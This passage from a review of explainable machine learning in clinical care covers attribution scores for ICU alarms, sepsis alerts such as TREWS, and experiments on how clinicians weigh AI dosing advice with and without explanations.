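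Something similar happened in lung cancer with canakinumab, which blocks another inflammatory signal, interleukin-1β. *NLRP3 signalling in NSCLC* traces the first hint of a benefit to a randomised trial in 10,061 people who had survived a heart attack and had high CRP. In an exploratory analysis, those on the highest dose developed lung cancer at a third of the rate in the comparison group. *Repositioning canakinumab for non-small cell lung cancer* (Lythgoe and Prasad, 2022) reports that four large cancer trials began before a dedicated study had confirmed this finding.

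The genetic evidence was less encouraging. Yang, Schooling and Kwok (2021), in *Mendelian randomization study of interleukin (IL)-1 family and lung cancer*, found no clear link between lung cancer and any member of the interleukin-1 family after correcting for the number of comparisons. Trials in lung cancer patients were also disappointing. In one, summarised in *The promise of IL-1β modulation in NSCLC clinical context*, median survival was 20.8 months with canakinumab added to standard treatment and 20.2 months with a placebo added instead. In another, canakinumab did not significantly delay the return of cancer after surgery. These trials do not rule out that the drug prevents lung cancer, because the heart patients had not been diagnosed with it when they started treatment. But they do not support prescribing canakinumab to a lung cancer patient on the basis of an inflammatory protein's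 high score.

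## Alarms and early warnings in intensive care and surgery

Staff in intensive care may have only minutes to respond to an alarm, whereas a laboratory can take years to study a gene that scored highly in a model. Some developers of alarm systems use attribution scores only to choose a model's inputs, so bedside staff don't see them. Others display the scores next to the warning as the reasons for it. A misleading score is more dangerous when it is displayed, because a doctor or nurse may act on it.

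### Choosing the inputs of an alarm

A bedside monitor usually sounds an alarm when a single signal crosses a limit. Many of these alarms are false, often because a sensor has come loose or the patient has moved, and staff who hear too many false alarms start to ignore the real ones. Zaeri-Amirani, Afghah and Mousavi (2018), in *A Feature Selection Method Based on Shapley Value to False Alarm Reduction*, tried to recognise false alarms by combining three signals: the electrocardiogram, arterial blood pressure and the pulse measured by a light sensor on the skin. They used recordings from 220 patients whose monitors had signalled a life-threatening heart rhythm. Experts had judged 50 of the alarms true and 170 false.

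The researchers summarised each recording in 380 numbers, such as averages and ranges, which is far too many inputs for 220 patients. To find the most useful ones, they computed Shapley values with the classifier's performance as the profit to share out. A group of inputs $S$ had the value

$$v(S) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \mu \cdot \text{specificity}}{1+\mu}$$

Sensitivity is the proportion of true alarms that the classifier labels as true, and specificity is the proportion of false alarms that it labels as false. The parameter $\mu$ is the weight given to specificity. With $\mu = 1$, an input that raises sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.70 and leaves specificity unchanged adds 0.05. The team could not try every group of inputs, so they sampled groups of fewer than 20 and kept the 20 inputs with the highest values.

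The classifier had a higher sensitivity with inputs chosen this way than with inputs from any other selection method the team compared. A classifier that suppresses alarms can still silence true ones. Even at a sensitivity of 0.90, it would silence five of the 50 true alarms, which a ward could hardly accept when each signals a possibly fatal heart rhythm. That would not be a flaw in the Shapley values, because the researchers used them to find which inputs help a classifier, which requires no claim about causes.

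A much larger study, *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2020), tested a system that predicts circulatory failure, in which the heart and blood vessels no longer supply the organs with enough blood. The system predicted 90% of these events in the test data, with 82% identified more than two hours ahead. It raised 0.05 alarms per patient per hour, or about one an hour on a ward with 20 patients. In an earlier version of the paper, *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019), the first alarm came on average 2 hours and 32 minutes before the event.

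The earlier version also describes how the team used SHAP to select inputs. They constructed 5,278 inputs from the records of 36,098 admissions to an intensive care unit in Bern and ranked them by the average size of their SHAP scores. The full model used the top 500. A compact model that used only inputs derived from 17 common, highly ranked variables had an area under the curve of 0.939, compared with 0.940 for the full model. A simple decision tree that used only the latest lactate, blood pressure and drug doses reached 0.883.

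The ranking therefore helped the team make the model much smaller with almost no loss of accuracy, but it did not show which variables the model needed. When Hyland and colleagues removed the 20 top-ranked variables one at a time, only removing lactate noticeably reduced performance, presumably because the remaining variables could substitute for any of the other 19.

The system raises an alarm when the predicted risk crosses a threshold, then stays silent for 30 minutes. SHAP played no part in triggering the alarm. The team tested the system on past records, so these results do not show how staff would respond to its alarms, with or without reasons.

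### Reasons for a low-oxygen warning

During an operation, a sensor shows the anaesthetist the patient's blood oxygen level, but the anaesthetist can see a shortage only once the level has started to fall. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, developed Prescience, a system that predicts whether oxygen saturation will drop to 92% or below in the next five minutes. They trained and tested it on records from 53,126 operations at two hospitals.

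Prescience displays the risk together with reasons. In one example, the patient's odds of low oxygen are 2.4 times the typical odds. The display splits this into a factor of 1.9 for a high body mass index, 1.4 for a low tidal volume (the amount of gas the patient exhales per breath), 0.75 for a normal pulse and 1.2 for everything else. These factors are attribution scores in another form, since their logarithms add up to the change in log-odds.

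To test Prescience, the researchers replayed recorded operations to five anaesthetists. In 198 cases the anaesthetists estimated, before the operation, the risk of low oxygen at any point during it, and in 523 cases the risk over the next five minutes. Each anaesthetist had help from Prescience in about half of the cases and saw only the patient's data in the rest, so nobody judged the same case twice. The table gives the areas under the curve.

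| Task | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time during the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The anaesthetists clearly predicted better with Prescience. But they always saw the predicted risk and the reasons together, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons helped. An anaesthetist who copied the predicted risk and ignored the reasons would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, better than the assisted anaesthetists. Lundberg and colleagues point out that anaesthetists who moved away from the system's prediction were more likely to be wrong than right. Some may have trusted a correct prediction because of the reasons, while others may have used the reasons as an excuse to reject it. Testing whether the reasons helped would have required a third condition that showed the risk alone.

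The researchers also suggest that a large share of the predicted events may be preventable, because 20% of the risk prediction depends on drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls. This confuses a share of the prediction with a share of the events. They checked the explanations by changing inputs and observing how the model's output changed, but this tests only the model's behaviour and doesn't show whether changing those drugs or settings would prevent events in patients.

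Low tidal volume could have the same factor of 1.4 in two patients who need different care. If one patient is breathing too shallowly, the anaesthetist can help by supporting the breathing. If the anaesthetist has set the ventilator to small breaths to protect the other patient's injured lungs, larger breaths could do harm.

The oxygen setting is harder to judge. Predicted risk rose when patients inhaled gas with less than 40% oxygen, and Lundberg and colleagues suggest that the common practice of giving about 30% may be harmful. Predicted risk also rose at high oxygen levels, but they think this could be due to confounding, probably because anaesthetists turn up the oxygen for patients who are already in trouble. That habit would also make low settings look safer than they are, because the patients who receive them tend to be well. The warning about low settings is therefore more believable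 than the one about high settings, although only a trial could show how much extra oxygen would help.

Low attribution scores need the same caution as high ones. When the researchers asked four anaesthetists which risk factors they consider before an operation, lung disease came second and asthma fourth. Neither was important in the model, because the hospitals' records captured both poorly.

Researchers in the field still treat inputs with high attribution scores as things to change. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026), a review of work published up to March 2026, describes SHAP as "identifying modifiable intraoperative targets". SHAP can identify inputs that influence a prediction, and a doctor can tell which of them are modifiable, but neither step establishes that modifying them would help the patient.

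### What TREWS shows and what clinicians make of it

Unlike Prescience, which provided explanations in an experiment, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) provides them in routine care. Developed at Johns Hopkins University, it monitors hospital patients for sepsis and prompts a doctor or other qualified clinician to confirm the diagnosis, dismiss the alert or postpone the decision. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the screen and reports interviews with 13 physicians and seven nurses who used the system at a 285-bed hospital.

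The screen lists the measurements in the model with their values and puts a star next to the most important ones. To decide which measurements to star, the program replaces each value with the population average and calculates how much the predicted risk changes. This is the same calculation as resetting lactate in the first worked example, so the stars address the model question directly. But the screen does not show how large each change is. Because the program ranks changes by size and ignores their direction, a normal value that lowers the predicted risk could also get a star.

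The interviewed clinicians made little use of this information. They had too little time to explore it and did not think that understanding the logic behind a particular alert would change their decision. Some wrongly believed that TREWS only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. Clinicians trusted TREWS because they had seen it work, colleagues had recommended it, or they knew how the developers had tested it. One emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see", so clinicians also relied on examining the patient.

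The design of TREWS may partly explain this lack of interest. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers made it wait for a sign of organ damage before raising an alert, so doctors could usually find the reasons for concern in the patient and had less need of a list. An alert that came before any symptoms would be harder to check. But when clinicians were asked what would convince them to act on such an alert, their suggestions included clinical trials and the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis. The hospital may not be typical, and the researchers interviewed only people who had used TREWS for at least six months and agreed to take part, so clinicians who disliked it may be missing.

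TREWS raised 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. By comparison, Henry and colleagues cite response rates of 6% to 45% for most other alert systems. In the underlying study, *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), use of the tool was associated with treatment that began 1.85 hours earlier.

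Patients also seemed to do better when clinicians responded quickly. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review by Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), summarises a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). According to the review, the study can't establish that the alert caused the difference, because the clinicians' responses weren't randomised. For example, doctors may confirm sepsis faster in patients with typical symptoms, who may be easier to treat.

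Other reviews omit this caution. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* presents the finding as evidence that an alert "can meaningfully impact patients' outcomes". This may well be true, but the study compared quick responses with slow or missing ones, and every alert had the same kind of screen. Even if acting sooner explained the whole difference in mortality, the study could not show that the stars contributed. Measuring their effect would require showing some clinicians the alert with stars and others the alert without them.

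Randomised evidence on sepsis alerts has the same gap. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies measured patient outcomes or care after an alert went into use. One was a trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. The trial is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it could not isolate the value of an explanation because it compared an alert with no alert.

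### Inputs that record what staff have already done

A list of reasons can mislead staff even when it describes the model correctly, because many inputs in hospital records reflect the staff's own decisions. For example, doctors order a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, when they suspect a serious infection. A model that uses the order as an input can predict sepsis before the laboratory has any result.

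Suppose 2% of patients have sepsis, and a doctor puts one patient's risk at 30% and orders a culture. The model has learned that 30% of patients with such an order have sepsis, so it also returns 30%. If the doctor treats this as an independent second opinion, they count the same suspicion twice. The model's estimate raises the odds of sepsis from 2:98 to 30:70, a factor of 21. Applying that factor to the doctor's own odds of 30:70 gives 9:1, or a 90% risk, although there is no new information about the patient.

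Something like this may have happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial system. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary published in 2026, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases when it could use all the data. The figure fell to 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture. The commentary's conclusion that the model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology" is probably too strong, because sepsis is harder to recognise early on and even a model that used only vital signs would do worse with earlier data. But the drop shows that the 87% figure is a poor guide to how well the model can warn doctors who are not yet worried.

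Displaying the reasons for an alert can help here. A doctor who sees "blood culture ordered" at the top of the list can recognise the suspicion as their own and discount the alert. The list is more likely to mislead a colleague who takes over the patient and doesn't know why the doctor ordered the test.

The circulatory failure model also reflects staff decisions, because its inputs include how often staff measured each variable. For one blood-clotting test, this frequency ranked above the test results, although the test's overall rank varied widely between splits of the data. Staff probably test more often when they are worried, so a high score for frequent testing does not mean that testing less would protect the patient.

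Drugs that patients were already receiving also ranked highly. Dobutamine, milrinone and two other drugs shared places six to nine in the ranking of Hyland and colleagues. Dobutamine and milrinone make the heart beat more strongly, and doctors give them to patients with weak circulation. Patients were classed as having circulatory failure if they had a lactate of at least 2 mmol/l and either low blood pressure or treatment with a drug that supports the circulation. A patient on dobutamine therefore already met one of the two criteria. Stopping the drug could take the patient out of the "failure" category while making their circulation worse.

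### A model that predicts the next treatment

A more recent model, described in *Towards actionable hypotension prediction predicting catecholamine therapy initiation* (Koebe, Saibel and colleagues, 2025), predicts whether intensive care staff will start a catecholamine or a similar drug within the next 15 minutes. Doctors use these drugs to support the circulation when fluids alone are not enough. The researchers chose to predict the staff's decision because a fixed blood-pressure limit does not reflect how doctors decide. In their data, staff often started the drugs while mean arterial pressure was still above the conventional limit of 65 mmHg.

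The model's area under the curve was 0.822, compared with 0.686 for a model that used only the latest blood pressure. But staff start these drugs in only about 0.2% of 15-minute periods. With the threshold set to catch at least 80% of the starts, only 0.43% of the model's alarms were correct, or about one in 230. It would also flag 39% of the periods in which staff did not start one of these drugs, which amounts to about 37 alarms per patient per day. The circulatory failure system, which suppresses repeated alarms, produces roughly one. Koebe and colleagues acknowledge that so many false positives could contribute to alarm fatigue.

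Low blood pressure had the greatest influence on the predictions, as expected. Treatment with sedatives, electrolytes such as potassium, or painkillers also raised the predicted risk. Koebe and colleagues interpret these inputs as signs that staff are treating a patient who is getting worse. Consistent with this, patients received sedatives in 80% of the stays in which staff started a catecholamine but in only 36% of the others.

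For sedatives, however, a causal explanation is also possible, because they can widen blood vessels and lower blood pressure. A doctor who sees "sedative running" as a reason might sensibly consider a smaller dose, but stopping an infusion because of "electrolytes running" would probably not help and could harm a patient whose potassium is low. The scores do not distinguish these cases, so the doctor has to know the pharmacology already.

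The choice of outcome causes a deeper problem. Koebe and colleagues hope to help clinicians decide when stronger treatment "is warranted", but their data record only when staff started it. If doctors at a hospital tend to wait too long with a certain group of patients, the model will give these patients a low predicted risk even when they need the drug. The explanation would then correctly list the reasons for the prediction, but the prediction would be about what the doctors will do. The asthma score in the pneumonia model also depended on doctors' habits, but the outcome there was something that happened to the patient rather than a decision by staff.

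This kind of model could still help with planning. A nurse who knows that a doctor is likely to order a catecholamine soon can prepare the infusion. For that purpose, it does not matter whether the sedative lowers blood pressure or merely indicates a very sick patient.

### When two explanations disagree

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same alarm. Suppose a model starts from a 10% risk of deterioration. It adds 20 percentage points if the heart rate, the breathing rate or both are high, and 8 points for a fever. A patient with all three abnormalities has a predicted risk of 38%.

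| Input | SHAP score | Change in risk when reset to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 10 | 0 |
| Breathing rate | 10 | 0 |
| Temperature | 8 | 8 |

SHAP ranks temperature last. A method that resets one value at a time, as TREWS does, would mark only temperature, because heart rate and breathing rate can each stand in for the other. Both methods describe the model correctly, but they measure different things, as in the lactate example. A clinician who knows this can infer from the disagreement that heart rate and breathing rate are interchangeable in the model.

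Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, studied how clinicians react to such disagreements. Seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units looked at a prototype that predicts up to eight hours ahead when a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early-warning score. For each of two patients, the prototype showed the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that triggered the score at the top, while the second method missed it. For the other, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

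The disagreement did not trouble the participants much as long as the alert was accurate. One senior doctor said that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong. Twelve of the 14 said that they should treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient and consider it alongside everything else they knew. If staff use an explanation only in this way, a disagreement does little harm, since the doctor would check the patient whether the explanation listed a high heart rate or a fever.

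The study is less reassuring about alerts in daily use. Rahman chose only cases in which the alert was correct, but ward staff have to decide whether an alert is correct. The participants also discussed a prototype on a computer screen, so the study did not measure whether disagreement would change their decisions under pressure. Rahman recommends further research on cases where the system's predictions conflict with clinicians' expectations.

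It is also unclear which explanations were correct, because the study tested whether they identified the vital sign that triggered the early-warning score, not whether they were faithful to the model. For example, a model might predict a fall in blood pressure from a rising heart rate. A faithful explanation would then give heart rate as the reason and fail the test, while an unfaithful one that gave blood pressure would pass.

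The participants mostly judged an explanation by whether it matched their own thinking. Twelve said a match increased their trust, and one senior doctor preferred a method because it "fits with my ground truth". Judging explanations this way can help a doctor spot an absurd alert, but it favours explanations that sound right over those that describe the model. Most doctors would have found a method more trustworthy if it hid the negative score for asthma in the pneumonia model, but they would then have missed the warning that the model was unsafe for deciding whom to send home.

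Disagreement matters more when staff treat the factor an explanation points to, because lowering a fever and slowing the heart are different treatments. One of the senior doctors would trust such a system to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose.

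## Experiments in which doctors saw treatment advice with explanations

Some programs recommend drugs and doses. The best known in intensive care is the AI Clinician, which advises on the treatment of sepsis. Sepsis often lowers blood pressure dangerously, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can kill, but experts disagree about the right dose for a particular patient. Two research teams used the program to test whether doctors follow such advice more readily when it comes with an explanation.

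### What the sepsis explanations explained

The AI Clinician learned from the records of past intensive-care patients, divided into four-hour blocks. It sorts each block into one of 750 groups by measurements such as vital signs and laboratory values. For each group, it estimates how 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses would affect survival, and it recommends the combination with the highest estimate. These estimates are meant to answer the patient question, but because doctors chose the treatments in the records, they can be confounded in the same way as the emulated cancer trials.

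In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) explained this advice with a SHAP chart. They trained a separate model for each group to predict whether a patient belonged to it, and the chart showed the five inputs that contributed most to that prediction. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) instead listed the five inputs on which the patient was closest to the group's average.

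Both explanations showed why the program put the patient in a particular group, but not why the recommended dose should help that group. The same five inputs would have appeared if the program had recommended the opposite treatment. One clinician who saw the SHAP chart could not understand why a low blood urea nitrogen would favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice.

### Four ways of using the advice

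Sivaraman and colleagues recruited 15 senior physicians, three physicians in specialist training and six advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. Each of the 24 clinicians made decisions about four real patients from a database while thinking aloud. They saw no advice for the first patient, a recommendation in words for the second, and a recommendation in words with the SHAP chart for the third. For the fourth, a different chart ranked five possible treatments and showed how often past clinicians had chosen each one. The order of the patients varied but the order of the displays did not, so growing familiarity with the system may explain some of the differences in results between displays.

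On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with words alone, and they reported that the chart increased their confidence more. But they chose the same treatment as the program in about 42% of decisions whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they had no advice. With 24 decisions per display, this is a difference between ten decisions and eight.

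From the recordings, the researchers identified four patterns of behaviour:

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Relied on their own assessment in every decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted parts of a recommendation and rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either accepted a recommendation or overrode it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

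Clinicians who ignored the advice had usually made up their minds already. Some admitted that the program had made them doubt their decision, but they did not change it. The three clinicians in the "consider" group felt unsure in three of their nine decisions, and then they deferred to the program.

The negotiators took the advice on fluids or on vasopressors, but not on both, in 14 of their 36 decisions. Others accepted a drug but questioned its dose or timing. One physician would have started with fluids and added the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient had not responded. Negotiators accepted the advice more readily when the patient seemed stable. One of them agreed to start a vasopressor before trying fluids, saying, "I think it's a coin toss anyway."

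Negotiation lets doctors use knowledge that the program lacks, but it can also produce a treatment that nobody has evaluated. For example, if the program recommends a vasopressor with very little fluid, a doctor might give the small amount of fluid but leave out the vasopressor, which follows neither the program nor usual practice. Something like this may have happened in the experiment. The share of decisions that matched the choice of a majority of senior physicians fell from 63% without advice to 50% with advice. Yet only six of the 36 decisions with advice that departed from the majority fully matched the program's recommendation.

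Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, for example from an ultrasound scan or from raising the patient's legs to see whether extra fluid would help. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that experiments should account for such reactions. Even incorrect advice can prompt a clinician to run a test that helps the patient, and a researcher who records only whether the clinician accepted or rejected the advice will miss that benefit.

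For the 2023 experiment, the researchers deliberately picked cases in which the program disagreed with past clinicians' most common choice. The correct treatment in these cases was unknown, so the experiment can't show which clinicians treated their patients best. The 42% measures only agreement with the program.

### How far prescriptions moved

Nagendran and colleagues tested 86 intensive-care doctors and asked for exact doses, which allowed them to measure smaller changes. Each doctor treated 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice. For some patients, the doctor saw only the medical data. For others, the doctor also saw either the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation with its explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different displays, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.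 The table gives the average difference from the doses prescribed by doctors who saw only the medical data.

| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI recommendation significantly changed what doctors prescribed, but the explanation did not substantially alter that effect, possibly because it was so simple. Several doctors commented that the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible, and a better explanation might have persuaded them more.

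The figures in the table show how much the extra information changed prescriptions, but not whether the change was towards the advice or away from it. A dose 50 ml above the comparison dose counts the same as one 50 ml below it. The researchers also measured how close each prescription came to the recommended dose, and this did not correlate with how useful the doctors said the explanations were. A doctor's statement that an explanation helped is therefore weak evidence that it affected the prescription.

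### Weight of advice

To measure movement towards advice, researchers can ask for a judgement before and after a person sees it. They then calculate the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{\text{final judgement} - \text{first judgement}}{\text{advice} - \text{first judgement}}$$

If a doctor first chooses 200 ml of fluid per hour, sees a recommendation of 400 and settles on 300, the weight given to the advice is 100/200 = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely.

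Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, used this measure with 32 physicians in Vienna, who estimated the chances of survival of 59 critically ill patients. The physicians received the same predetermined estimates from what they believed were two AI systems, one of which added a chart of the most influential factors. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 30% of cases the physicians did not change their estimates, and in the rest they typically moved them about halfway towards the advice.

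The researchers had generated the values in the chart at random. Months after the experiment, the physicians who remembered the systems rated how much they had trusted each one. The median was 7 out of 10 for the system with the chart and 4 for the other. Because the ratings were collected so late and only from those physicians, they are not very precise, but they suggest that a meaningless explanation can raise trust without making doctors follow the advice more closely.

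In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in npj Digital Medicine, clinicians changed their decisions more when the advice came with an explanation. The 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They judged case vignettes in sets of six, making a decision before and after they saw the system's advice. One display showed only the result, another added a SHAP chart, and a third added both the chart and a written clinical interpretation. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the displays so that it would not favour any of them.

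| Average score | Result only | Result and SHAP chart | Result, SHAP chart and written interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Trust and satisfaction are questionnaire totals, and higher scores are more favourable. All four measures were highest with the written interpretation. The low satisfaction score for the bare result is unsurprising because that display contained no explanation to rate.

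Clinicians who gave higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and usability also tended to accept the advice more. But satisfaction can rise without a clear rise in acceptance. Among clinicians in surgical departments, satisfaction rose from 18.0 with the bare result to 31.0 with the written interpretation, while the weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could be due to chance. In emergency departments, the weight of advice almost doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83. These groups were small, so the contrast between them may not hold in a larger study.

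### What the written interpretation added

Suppose a system recommends two units of blood for a patient about to have an operation. The SHAP chart shows that a low level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, raised the predicted need by 0.8 units. A written interpretation might explain that the patient has little haemoglobin to spare if the operation causes heavy bleeding, and that a transfusion would help maintain the oxygen supply.

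The score of 0.8 describes only how the model used the haemoglobin value. The written text makes a claim about what bleeding and transfusion would do to the patient, which someone with medical knowledge has to supply. The text may well be correct, but if so, that is because of what doctors know about blood loss, and someone could have written it without looking at the SHAP chart.

The rise in the weight of advice from 0.61 to 0.73 is therefore not evidence that clinicians understood the scores better. They may simply have found the medical reasons convincing. The researchers would have needed a fourth display, with the written interpretation but no chart, to find out whether the SHAP chart contributed anything to the third.

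The clinicians may also have preferred words to charts. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler way of scoring inputs, among medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood Occlusion-1 better and trusted it more. But once the researchers accounted for format, the only clear advantage was for Occlusion-1 in text over SHAP in a chart. They concluded that format often mattered more than content.

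A written reason can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. If the pneumonia model had classed a patient with asthma as low risk, a note that people with asthma tend to seek care early would have made the mistake easier to believe, though acting on it would still have been unsafe.

### When moving towards advice improves a decision

The doctor who moves from 200 to 300 ml per hour after a recommendation of 400 has a weight of advice of 0.5, whatever the patient needs. Whether the decision improves depends on the best dose:

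| Best dose | Error before advice | Error after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 300 | 100 | 0 |
| 250 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 |

In the second row, the doctor moved only halfway towards the advised dose and prescribed exactly the right amount. Accepting the advice fully would have given a weight of 1 and an error of 100 ml.

There is still a good argument for giving advice some weight. If the errors of the doctor and the system are independent and average zero, they partly cancel when the doctor combines the two judgements. Let $D$ be the average squared error of the doctor's first judgement and $A$ that of the advice. With a weight of $w$, the expected squared error of the final judgement is

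$$(1-w)^2 D + w^2 A$$

If the doctor and the system are equally accurate, giving the system's advice a weight of 0.5 halves the squared error. On these assumptions, the clinicians in the transfusion study who moved halfway after seeing only the result may have been using the advice very well.

Raising the weight from 0.50 to 0.73 reduces the expected error only if $A$ is less than about 63% of $D$. If the system was only as accurate as the clinicians, the more persuasive display would have made their decisions worse on average. Readers would need to know how accurate the advice was to interpret the higher weight as an improvement, and none of the study's four measures depends on that accuracy.

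The two sepsis experiments cannot fill this gap either, because nobody knows the best doses for their patients. None of the three experiments set out to compare good advice with bad. This comparison matters because, in experiments outside medicine, bad advice lowered people's accuracy and offset some of the gain from good advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) reports these experiments, which included a task on recognising sarcasm.

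### Unsafe and imperfect advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of sepsis advice. They placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin and a member of the research team playing a nurse. Each physician prescribed fluids and vasopressors for six patients, before and after seeing a recommendation for each. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was to dramatically increase vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

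The physicians could usually tell safe recommendations from unsafe ones. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out automatically, compared with 29% of the safe ones. The weight of advice did not show this ability, because it did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

The weight of advice also doesn't show how much a dose changed, because it divides the change by the distance between the doctor's initial dose and the advice. A weight of 0.1 means a change of 20 ml when the advice is 200 ml away and 100 ml when it is 1,000 ml away. Unsafe recommendations tend to be far from what a doctor would choose, so even a small weight can mean a large change. In the simulation, vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses shifted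 less after unsafe advice (40 ml per hour) than after safe advice (80 ml per hour).

Every recommendation came with four kinds of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations helped the physicians to catch unsafe recommendations. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence, using data from eye-tracking glasses worn by 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. The sample was too small to establish whether this difference was real.

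Doctors can also do better than the advice they receive. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations improved on the original decisions overall but performed significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers gave 228 American critical care physicians the system's advice for six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendations.

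Physicians given less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to them, made optimal choices in only 42.9% of decisions. The researchers suggest that a definite but weak recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. If this is right, advice can help a doctor who rejects it, and an experimenter who counted only agreement would record that as a failure. These percentages do not show how the physicians would have done without advice, so the advice may have helped less than the comparison with 31.8% suggests.

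### Insulin doses with plain and explained advice

Researchers can judge the value of an explanation more easily if they have a reference dose and also test the same advice without the explanation. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did both in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, first without advice, then with the system's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. The researchers measured each clinician's error as the distance from the doses that three specialists had agreed on.

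| | No advice | Recommended dose | Dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The error with the explained advice was significantly lower than with no advice, mainly because the less experienced clinicians improved. The plain dose reduced the error by 0.13 units and the explanation by a further 0.12, and neither step was statistically significant on its own. These results do not support the conclusion of He and colleagues that the plain dose contributed little and that explanations may be "indispensable" in some situations.

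The explanation may not account for the whole 0.12. All the clinicians saw the same cases in the same order of conditions, so by the last round they were judging each patient for the third time. A week's gap makes a case harder to remember but does not rule out an effect of practice. Randomising the order would have separated the effect of the explanation from that of repetition.

The explanations also contained more than ordinary attribution scores. The program scored pairs of inputs as well as single ones, and a panel of specialists helped to turn medical knowledge into rules for the scores. The program then chose the scores $\alpha$ that minimised

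$$\text{mismatch with the model}(\alpha) + \sum_k \lambda_k \cdot \text{violation of rule } k(\alpha)$$

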